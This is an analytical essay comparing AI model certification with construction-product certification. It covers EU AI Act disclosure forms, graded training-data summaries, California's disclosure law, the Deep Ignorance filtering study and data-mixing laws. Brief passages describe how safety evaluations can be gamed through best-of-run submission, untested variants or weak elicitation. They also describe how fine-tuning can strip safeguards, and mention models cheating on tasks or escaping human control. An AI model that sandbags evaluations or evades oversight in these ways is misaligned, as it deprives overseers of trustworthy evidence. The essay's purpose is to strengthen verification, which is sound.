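Arconic gave the Board the better of two test results. An AI developer could similarly test a model many times and submit only the best score. If a certifier requires a model to refuse at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, a model that refuses 98.5% of such requests has about a 12% chance of passing. If the developer tries ten fresh sets of requests, the chance of at least one pass is about 70%. The certifier therefore needs a list of every run, including any that the developer stopped early or considered faulty.

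A developer could retrain a model, keep its name and go on citing the old safety tests. It could also submit a version for testing that it never releases, as Kingspan did with its insulation in 2014. A certifier can catch both by comparing a hash of the tested files with a hash of the files in use. If the developer offers the model only online, customers have no files to check, so the certifier needs access to the developer's servers.

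**The product tested may differ from the product used.** Like the flat Reynobond sheet, a general-purpose AI model is often finished by someone else. Another company may fine-tune it, give it new instructions or connect it to tools, and tests of the original model don't cover the result. A developer might also test a model behind a filter that some customers won't use. Similarly, Apps writes that Celotex's insulation passed a large wall test in 2014 with the help of extra fire-resisting boards, which the company did not mention in its marketing. Celotex has since pointed out that the same wall passed without those boards in a test after the fire, but buyers in 2014 did not know what the laboratory had tested. Buyers of an AI model would need to know which filters, instructions and tools were in place during the test.

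**The certifier did not demand the data.** The AI equivalent would be a certifier that asks for full test records, receives the developer's published summary and issues the certificate anyway. Arconic ignored the duty to disclose that it already had, so a stricter one might not have helped with Reynobond. The Board could have asked the laboratory, CSTB, for the tests it had carried out, but never did. It wrote to CSTB in 2007, but only about quality control. CSTB treated its test reports as confidential to the customer, so the Board would probably have needed Arconic's permission. An AI certifier could make the developer's permission a condition of applying, then ask outside testers directly for all their findings.

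## What do the current documentation forms ask AI developers to disclose?

The EU's AI Act already requires developers who offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document some of the information a certifier would want, although for other purposes. They must publish a summary of their training content, and most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. There is an official form for the summary and another for the technical documentation. Developers of the most advanced models must also report on their safety tests.

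### The public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for public disclosure. The form applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market, including free and open-source ones, and covers all stages of training. Developers have had to publish a summary with each new model since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

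The developer first gives the model's name and version, and names any earlier model it modified. It then ticks one of three size ranges for each type of content. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3, whose data mix has about 6 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range as a model trained on the equivalent of 10,000 books. The developer also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data.

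The next part lists the data sources, and the required detail depends on how the developer obtained them. The developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training, but can describe the others in general terms. If a developer trains on 6 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 180 billion tokens. Olmo 3's entire midtraining stage, which strengthened its mathematics and code, used only 100 billion tokens. Post-training datasets are usually much smaller, so a summary may well not name the datasets that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests.

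For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer states only that it has such licences and what type of content they cover. It names other private datasets if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.

Developers that scrape websites must name their crawlers (the programs that collect the pages), explain their purpose and describe how they treated paywalls and websites' instructions not to crawl them. They must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. These requirements cover only pages that the developer collected itself or had someone collect for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it gives a name and a link instead of a list of domains.

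The developer also states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services, such as email. If it trained on synthetic data, it names the general-purpose models that generated the data, or describes them if they are not on the market. It describes in its own words any remaining sources, such as books it scanned or examples it paid people to write.

Finally, the developer describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The field on illegal content does not seem to cover filters for legal but dangerous text, such as published research on making viruses more transmissible.

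The Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact data mix. Two developers could use the same three public datasets of web pages, computer code and scientific papers, one in the proportions 90:5:5 and the other 40:40:20, and still report identical sources and size ranges. The summary also leaves out the order of the training data and how often the developer repeated any of it.

### The Model Documentation Form

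The second form is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission has endorsed as a way to comply with the AI Act. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* explains who may see each entry. A developer that doesn't use the form must still document the facts the law requires. Free and open-source models are generally exempt from this documentation unless they are in the most advanced category.

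The *Model Documentation Form* has separate columns for three recipients: the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission; national authorities; and "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products. The table below lists the main entries. The word counts are recommendations, and the numbers of significant figures are minimums.

| What the developer records | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
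|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions, release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash, "where available" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or prohibited uses | 200 words | 200 words | 200 words |
| Hardware, software and other means of integration | No | No | 300 words |
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training stages and reasons for design choices | 600 words | 600 words | No |
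| Origin of the data | Six tick-boxes | Six tick-boxes | Six tick-boxes |
| Cleaning and processing of the data | 300 words | 300 words | 300 words |
| Selection and scope of the data; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | 1,100 words | 1,100 words | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
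| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

The AI Office therefore gets about 2,000 words on the data and the training. The reported numbers are precise enough to show the scale of a training run, which matters legally because the AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They are much too coarse to account for individual sources, since a figure of 6.0 trillion tokens could be off by 50 billion in either direction, the equivalent of 500,000 books.

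The authenticity field would be the most useful one for a certifier, but it has gaps. A developer that offers its model only as an online service can give the service's web address, but may later replace the model behind that address. Downstream companies don't receive this field, even though they might want to check that they are still using the model they tested. The form also has no field for a hash of the training data, so nothing in it ties the data described to the weights released.

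Developers give downstream companies the part of the form intended for them, without waiting for a request. They must also answer these companies' requests for further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days and subject to the protection of trade secrets. Authorities see the form only when the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only entries strictly necessary for the task. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. The AI Office can also ask for necessary information that the form doesn't cover, so it could in principle demand the exact data mix.

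### What developers must report about tests

Neither form has a field for test results. The AI Act's *Annex XI*, which lists what developers must document, has one section for all general-purpose models and another for those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect society as a whole. Every developer must describe the data it used for testing, but only developers of models with systemic risk must document the results. They must also describe any fine-tuning and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

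For models with systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also commits developers to sending the AI Office a much more demanding document, the "Model Report". It is due by the time they release the model, or up to 15 business days later if they first send an interim version. The developer must always assess four risks: that the model helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; that it helps with large cyberattacks; that it manipulates people on a large scale; and that humans lose control of it. In the report, the developer explains why it considers these and any other systemic risks acceptable, and states how the model should behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions.

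The developer must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risks. It must explain how it scored the tests and how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, since a weak attempt could make a dangerous model look harmless. A report of this kind would have had to include Arconic's failed cassette test. But Arconic ignored a similar duty, and the AI Office may not know about a test that the developer leaves out.

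Developers also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use these to see what the questions were like and whether the scoring made sense, but five samples are too few to confirm the score. If 2% of a model's answers are dangerous, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 150. The AI Office may ask for more samples, but the developer still draws them, whereas a notified body under system 1+ chooses the steel bars itself.

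Outside evaluators with no financial dependence on the developer must also test the model. They should get enough time (usually 20 business days) and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip this step if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify as similarly safe or safer, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no differences between the two models, and foresee no new dangers, that would materially raise the risk.

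This exception resembles the rule that lets a manufacturer test one product type and sell several variants of it. The developer decides whether the exception applies but must justify the decision in its report.

If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its safety argument, for example through further post-training, it must repeat the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed or another exception applies. A comparable rule for insulation would have required Kingspan to reassess its board in 2006, before selling the new foam.

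These duties still depend largely on what developers choose to report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that makes this complaint. In the letter, three civil-society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as computation and evaluation results.

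### Who the forms are meant to help

The European Commission designed the public summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a certification file. The Commission also hopes the summary will let people learn whether a company trained on their personal data, help downstream companies judge how diverse the data are, and help researchers study the data's limitations and risks. It adds that markets may become more competitive if developers reveal whether they trained on another model's outputs.

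The summary is most useful to copyright holders whose content is on a large website or in a well-known dataset. A national newspaper will probably find its domain on the list of a developer that scraped it. A novelist will find it harder to tell whether a developer used their novel, because the lists show websites, not individual works. A pirated copy could have come from a site the novelist doesn't recognize, or from a dataset below the 3% threshold. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary, and the AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work.

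Such evidence matters in a pending case in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about the chatbot's answers relevant, since the chatbot had presumably used the articles there. But he advised the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the articles. A domain list could give some publishers the missing evidence, but those outside the top 10% would still have to find it elsewhere.

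The forms serve downstream companies better, at least for integration. These companies learn what the model is for and what they need to run it, and they can ask questions. They learn less about whether it suits their customers. An Estonian bank could see Estonian listed in the public summary, but not whether it made up 1% of the text or 0.001%. The form's section on bias goes only to the authorities. The bank would have to test the model in Estonian, which would be sensible even if it knew the percentage.

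The Commission kept the data mix out of the public summary to protect trade secrets. Competitors could copy the precise mix, and copyright holders generally don't need it to enforce their rights. The Commission required detail only where people need it to exercise their rights. The summary can say little about licensed work because the rightsholders already know about the licence. Developers have to name large public datasets because these are not secret. This seems a reasonable compromise for a public document.

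Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for why the Model Documentation Form also leaves out the training-data mix, since everyone who receives the form must keep it confidential. Steelmakers show a notified body their plant and production records without publishing them, and AI developers could do the same. However, the AI Act doesn't provide for a notified body to receive such a file on a general-purpose model.

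### Bills of materials

Software developers have a more systematic way to list what a program contains. Most programs include components that other people wrote, so a developer can publish a "bill of materials", a file that lists these components in a format other programs can read. If someone finds a security flaw in a component, users can search these files to see which of their programs contain that component.

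The two main bill-of-materials formats now have fields for AI. In SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, a developer can record that it trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, and can describe each dataset's size, origin and known biases. In CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP, a developer can list a model as a component with a hash, and attach its datasets and test scores. If a dataset turned out to contain illegal images, a company with complete bills of materials could quickly find every model it had trained on that dataset. Doing the same with the EU's public summaries would mean reading them one by one, and they might omit a small dataset.

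These are only formats, and developers can leave most of the AI fields empty. The US Department of Commerce's 2021 list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials includes the supplier, the component's name and version, its relationship to other components, and the author and date of the bill. It doesn't include the amount of each component, which matters little for ordinary software because a flawed component is either present or absent, but may matter a great deal for training data. A bill of materials is also the developer's own statement, and it can be just as wrong as a written description even if it is neatly structured.

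### Compared with a construction assessor's file

The next table compares these documents with what a notified body has when it assesses a steel bar under system 1+.

| What the construction assessor has | Public summary | Model Documentation Form | Model Report (systemic risk only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined product type | Version name | Version name; hash or web address where available | List of versions and how their risks and safeguards differ |
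| Prescribed characteristics and test methods | None | None | Four prescribed risks; developer chooses limits and methods |
| Full test results | None | None | All results relevant to systemic risks |
| Production records and plant inspections | Description of copyright measures and removal of illegal content | Short descriptions of training and data processing | Description of safety measures |
| Samples chosen by an outsider | None | None | Tests by outside evaluators, with exceptions |

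For most models, the largest gap is in testing. The AI forms don't list characteristics to report on, so they have no equivalent of the "NULL" entries in a construction declaration. If a form doesn't say how often the model invents facts, a buyer can't tell whether the developer never tested this or tested it and left out a poor result.

The Model Report comes closer, but the developer writes much of the requirement as well as the evidence, because it defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. That alone need not prevent certification, since EU construction law also leaves most performance levels to the maker and the buyer. But that law prescribes how to measure performance, so class B panels from different factories are comparable. AI developers choose their own evaluations, provided that these are rigorous and at least "state-of-the-art", so two companies could report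 the same score on tests of very different difficulty.

The forms also contain descriptions in places where a construction assessor would see records. If a developer says it filtered its data before training, the AI Office can read up to about 400 words on its methods for detecting unsuitable sources. Neither form requires the filter's dated log, which would be the equivalent of the measurements a steel inspector can check for a particular melt.

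The AI Act doesn't require third-party certification for general-purpose models. The outside evaluators report what they found, but they don't certify the model, and signing the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the law. (High-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, have separate assessment rules.)

Technical standards could eventually fill part of the gap. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model that meets an officially recognised European standard would be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. No such standard exists yet, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the standards now in development as being for high-risk systems. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission wants to see how the Code works before it turns to standards for general-purpose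 models, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. A standard would also only help to show that a developer had met its duties under the Act. For models without systemic risk, those duties mainly concern documentation and copyright, so a developer could meet them in full even if its model answers dangerous questions.

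## What have developers disclosed so far, and does anyone check it?

The largest AI developers seem to have published no summaries of their training content for at least five months after the EU began requiring them in August 2025. They have published many since, but most are vague. The EU's AI Office can now fine developers who break the rules, and it has started by asking them questions.

### Grading the public summaries

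Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out to find and grade every public summary. They searched the web, model repositories, technical reports and developers' legal pages. By 20 January 2026 they had found only four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told journalists that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. The researchers also graded a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model because its layout resembled the official form.

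The researchers graded each summary by dividing the form into 242 items, such as whether the developer gives its contact details. Each item scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important items have more weight. Items about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a "transparency" score, and items about accessibility and comprehension count towards "usefulness". One researcher graded each summary and a second checked the grades.

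| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Bielik lost points because its developers referred readers to outside papers for details of its public data sources. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

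These grades show how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI says it trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires little detail, so a short summary could still earn an A for usefulness. The researchers also had only the published documents and did not have the training data, so a developer that clearly and completely described the wrong datasets could get a high grade.

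Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which keeps grading new summaries on a public website. By 7 August 2026, the Lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The website's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries by 2 December 2026. The Lab had graded 64 of them and listed another 46 models whose summaries it could not find.

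Only 11 of the 64 graded summaries got a B+ or better for usefulness. Apart from Adobe's, they came from smaller companies and from open or public projects such as Apertus. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. These companies have far more staff than the Swiss AI Initiative, which developed Apertus, so the form can't be too difficult for them. They may have more to lose by filling it in well, because copyright holders can use the answers in court.

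The AI Accountability Lab's estimate of 46 missing summaries is preliminary and depends on what counts as a separate model. As of August, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab thinks OpenAI might not have needed a second summary if Sol is a modified version of Luna. Google published one document for a broad family of models, although the Lab says their training differed significantly. A certifier of training data would need a rule like the one for product types in construction. For example, one certificate could cover several models only if their developer trained them on the same data.

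### What the summaries leave out

Many developers say they used Common Crawl, a web archive, but don't say which version. The archive's operators periodically release new versions, each with pages collected at a different time. Without knowing the version, a publisher can't look up whether its articles were in the one the developer used.

In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had listed the main websites it scraped, although the form requires it. For example, the Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, though Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Some developers, including Mistral, also didn't name their crawlers, and website owners can't easily block a crawler without knowing its name.

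Other answers are too vague to check. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content. An assessor couldn't verify Microsoft's statement, because it would be true whether or not the company had filtered anything. To make it certifiable, Microsoft would have to say which filter it ran, on which data and when.

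The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summaries in a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its documentation for each model. The Lab says it found some other developers' pages almost by accident, although the AI Act expects developers to publish the summary alongside the model.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrections. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

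The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says officials contacted developers who had published no summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

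So far, officials mostly check whether developers have completed the paperwork. The European Commission says the AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the form "correctly", but will not check whether the developer used specific works. That limit is sensible, because officials couldn't trace millions of books and articles for every model. But it leaves open how far they will check the summary as a whole. They could, for example, ask a developer for the crawl records behind its list of top domains and recalculate the list. This would show whether the list matches the records, but not whether the records are complete.

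Officials may learn about missing records from insiders, such as an engineer who helped prepare an undeclared dataset that outsiders could not detect from the summary. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models.

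The AI Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

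Whether the current staff is enough depends on what the AI Office tries to check. A small academic project graded 64 summaries in less than a year, so 34 officials could probably check whether every developer has completed the form, even alongside their other duties. Inspecting the data and records behind even a few summaries would take much more work. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That may well be the best way to reduce large risks, but it would leave most training-data summaries unchecked.

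### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who make generative AI systems available to the public in the state must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the data's sources, the dates of collection, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

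An artist who suspects that a developer used one of her drawings won't find a list of works in these statements. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that she may learn a dataset's source and when it was collected. She could then check whether her drawing was on that source at the time. If it was, she would have reason to investigate further, but no proof that the developer used it.

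California has no official form for the disclosure, so developers can present the information as they like. The state also hasn't assigned an agency to enforce the law. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the twelve topics as one violation, a developer that published nothing would owe at most $30,000, though a court might count differently. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money. A novelist, for example, would have to show a loss caused by the missing statement itself, not by the training.

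Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the law. It argued, among other things, that forced disclosure would destroy its trade secrets, and that the state would thereby be taking its property without compensation. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against the company during the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. To win on this point, xAI needed to show that the particular facts it would have to publish were trade secrets.

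The ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that it was likely to win to get an injunction. The federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI reports.

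xAI has published EU training-data summaries for at least two Grok models, and the AI Accountability Lab graded those summaries C and C+ for transparency. A company can evidently disclose something about its data without giving up the secrets it cares about, though perhaps only by being vague. The trade-secret argument would also be weaker against a rule that let developers show their data to a certifier in confidence.

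### Which disclosure serves which purpose

Shen and colleagues argue that even if every developer filled in the EU form honestly, many people still wouldn't get the information that such laws are meant to give them. They call this the "specification gap". The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same problem. It makes it easy to compare how much AI developers disclose, and ten of its indicators cover data, such as its size and whether it includes copyrighted material. But the indicators aren't tied to particular goals, such as protecting privacy.

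Shen and colleagues therefore sort disclosures by what the recipient gets. The simplest is a description of the dataset or of how the developer obtained it. The EU summary and the California statements contain only descriptions. The next level up is a "membership query", in which someone submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data. An outsider might also get part of the data, such as a random sample, or all of it. The table gives the minimum that Shen and colleagues think each goal requires.

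| Goal | Minimum disclosure | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that doesn't use personal data | Description of the dataset | Users have no tools for a full check |
| Find out whether a model's training data included your name or likeness | Membership query | You can test whether the model reveals it, but can't prove it was absent |
| Find out whether a developer used your copyrighted work | Membership query | Only with access to the data |
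| Show that the developer had the necessary licences | Description of how it obtained the data | Hard to check; regulators may depend on complaints |
| Show that the data represent a population | Large random sample or all the data | Yes, from the data |
| Find out whether test questions were in the training data | Membership query | Fully only with the data; test results may give hints |
| Choose a product whose data workers were fairly paid | Description of data workers and their pay | Not at present |

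No current law requires developers to answer membership queries, according to Shen and colleagues. The closest thing in the EU is the Commission's voluntary procedure for asking about unlisted websites, which doesn't cover individual works.

Even a compulsory query service would have limits. A search for a novel might match a review that quotes two pages of it, so the operator would have to decide how much overlap counts as a match. If the developer reports no match, the novel's author can't tell whether it searched all its data or only the part it wanted to disclose. A certifier could inspect the dataset once and confirm that the search tool covers all of it, so that each author wouldn't need access.

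The certifier would face the same problem on a larger scale, because a dataset may include files that the developer never used for training or leave out files that it did use. Shen and colleagues consider omissions very difficult to detect unless the checker already knows what to look for. Omissions matter most for a claim such as "the developer used no unlicensed books", since the developer could hand over trillions of tokens of licensed text and keep back one folder of pirated novels. Even full access is therefore not enough to verify this claim without evidence that ties the data to the model.

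### The comparison with food labels

Policymakers and researchers often compare data disclosures to nutrition labels, a comparison that Shen and colleagues think should worry them because US authorities rarely check those labels. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the agriculture department later gave up on random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

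These figures are old and cover only two vitamins, so they don't show that half of all label information is wrong. Both vitamins can break down during storage, so a measured value may differ from the label even if the manufacturer was honest. Regulators can also enforce a rule without an injunction, by warning a company or asking it to recall a product. Still, the figures support the narrower point that a mandatory, standardised label can be inaccurate for years if nobody tests the product.

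A training-data disclosure is harder than a food label to check by testing the product. Anyone can buy a tin of soup and have a laboratory measure its salt. Competitors also have a reason to check. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over claims about the pomegranate in one of its drinks. A rival AI developer can buy access to a model, or download it if the weights are public, but can't measure how many books went into it. A model may have learned from a text without repeating it, so failing to get the text out of the model is little proof that it wasn't in the training data.

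In another respect, AI regulators have an easier job than US food regulators. Food regulators oversee hundreds of thousands of claims, whereas the AI Accountability Lab's December lists contain 126 summaries, including missing ones. One inspection of a training dataset would apply to every copy of the model, while the next batch of a food may differ from the one inspected. Even a small agency could inspect a few training runs in depth each year, choosing them at random so that every developer would have a reason to keep honest records. The US experience is a good reason to budget for such inspections from the start.

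Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers name one responsible agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. California's law does badly on all three. The EU has named the AI Office and allows large fines, so its main weakness is resources. Penalties matter because honest disclosure can be expensive. A developer that admits to using pirated books invites a copyright suit, so it may prefer to stay silent and risk a $2,500 penalty. A possible fine of 3% of turnover makes silence much less attractive if the developer expects to be caught.

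Enforcement aside, a nutrition label is useful because doctors know what salt does to the body, so someone with high blood pressure can act on the salt content. A buyer who learned that 2% of a model's training data came from medical journals would not know whether its medical advice was any good. Shen and colleagues point out that a model trained on data that represent the population can still be biased, and that one trained on unrepresentative data can be unbiased because developers can give some examples more weight during training. An accurate label could therefore support a claim about the data, but the buyer still wouldn't know how the model behaves.

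## How far does knowing the training data tell you how a model will behave?

Training data are a good guide to what a language model doesn't know and a fair guide to how well it predicts text on average. They are a much worse guide to its behavior, such as whether it gives reckless advice or cheats on a task. Researchers have changed models' behavior with small datasets on unrelated subjects, and Google once changed it by accident through a penalty in the training procedure.

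### Leaving out dangerous biology

A maker of mineral wool can skip the fire test because the product contains almost nothing that burns. Similarly, a model that has never read about making viruses more dangerous might be unable to explain how to do it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models from scratch on text with that subject removed.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. One trained on unfiltered text. To filter the text for the others, the team collected suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on "dual-use" biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining set and 9.36% of those in a smaller set for the final stage. A weaker filter treated the pretraining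 set the same way, but sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which checked whether the text concerned the unwanted topics. That program kept almost half of them. It used less than 1% of the computation that training needed.

The team then had to measure how much the filtered models knew about biology related to weapons. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has multiple-choice questions on parts of this biology that are harmless in themselves. The team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge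 and common sense.

The ignorance was also hard to reverse. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that a developer added in post-training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models with 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of dual-use biology text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly broke the main competing safeguard. This durability is valuable to a certifier because few properties of a general-purpose model are likely to survive modification by other companies.

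The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. They answered well when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant biology paper before each question. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore be little safer than an unfiltered one, at least for facts that are easy to find. A certifier could state that the model had not learned the facts, but couldn't rule out that it would help with them.

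O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the training text, expecting this to reduce the models' knowledge further. It often raised their scores on the dangerous questions instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the test. Although they were experts and knew exactly what they had added, they wrongly predicted the direction of its effect.

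The successful part of the experiment is still the best case for composition-based assurance, which infers a product's properties from what it is made of. But the evidence comes from a few models of one modest size, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Regulators exempted materials from fire tests only after people had burned many similar products, and nobody has yet tested filtered models in comparable numbers. Developers of leading models have publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they judged the result. A certifier would need all of these details just to compare a new model with the ones in the experiment.

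### Predicting average performance from the data mix

Developers have a commercial reason to understand how training data affect a model, since a good data mix saves computation. They can train many small models on different mixes, fit an equation called a data-mixing law to the results, and use it to choose the mix for a large model.

The laws usually predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss is better. In a well-known law from Ye and colleagues, the loss on test domain *i* is

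L<sub>i</sub> = c<sub>i</sub> + k<sub>i</sub> · exp(t<sub>i1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>i2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + t<sub>iM</sub>r<sub>M</sub>)

Here r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>M</sub> are the shares of the M sources in the mix, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the small models. If t<sub>ij</sub> is negative, adding more of source *j* lowers the loss on domain *i*.

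The two developers whose EU summaries would look the same had data mixes containing 5% and 40% code. If the loss on code were 1.2 + exp(−2 × the share of code), with constants invented for this example, the first developer's model would have a loss of about 2.10 and the second's about 1.65. The first model would typically give the correct next token a probability of roughly 12%, and the second roughly 19%. Someone who knew the exact mix and the constants could predict this large difference in coding skill without testing either model.

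In practice the constants are hard to estimate. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the data-mixing methods of the time gave inconsistent results because they estimated the constants in their mixing laws inaccurately. Re-estimating the constants throughout training lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as much as 12 points in one setting.

Newer laws do better. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several by training new models on the mix each one recommends. The paper's own law gave lower perplexity than the exponential law above and three others in all four experimental settings. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the equation. On larger models, with up to 55 billion weights, its recommended mixes gave higher benchmark scores than competing methods.

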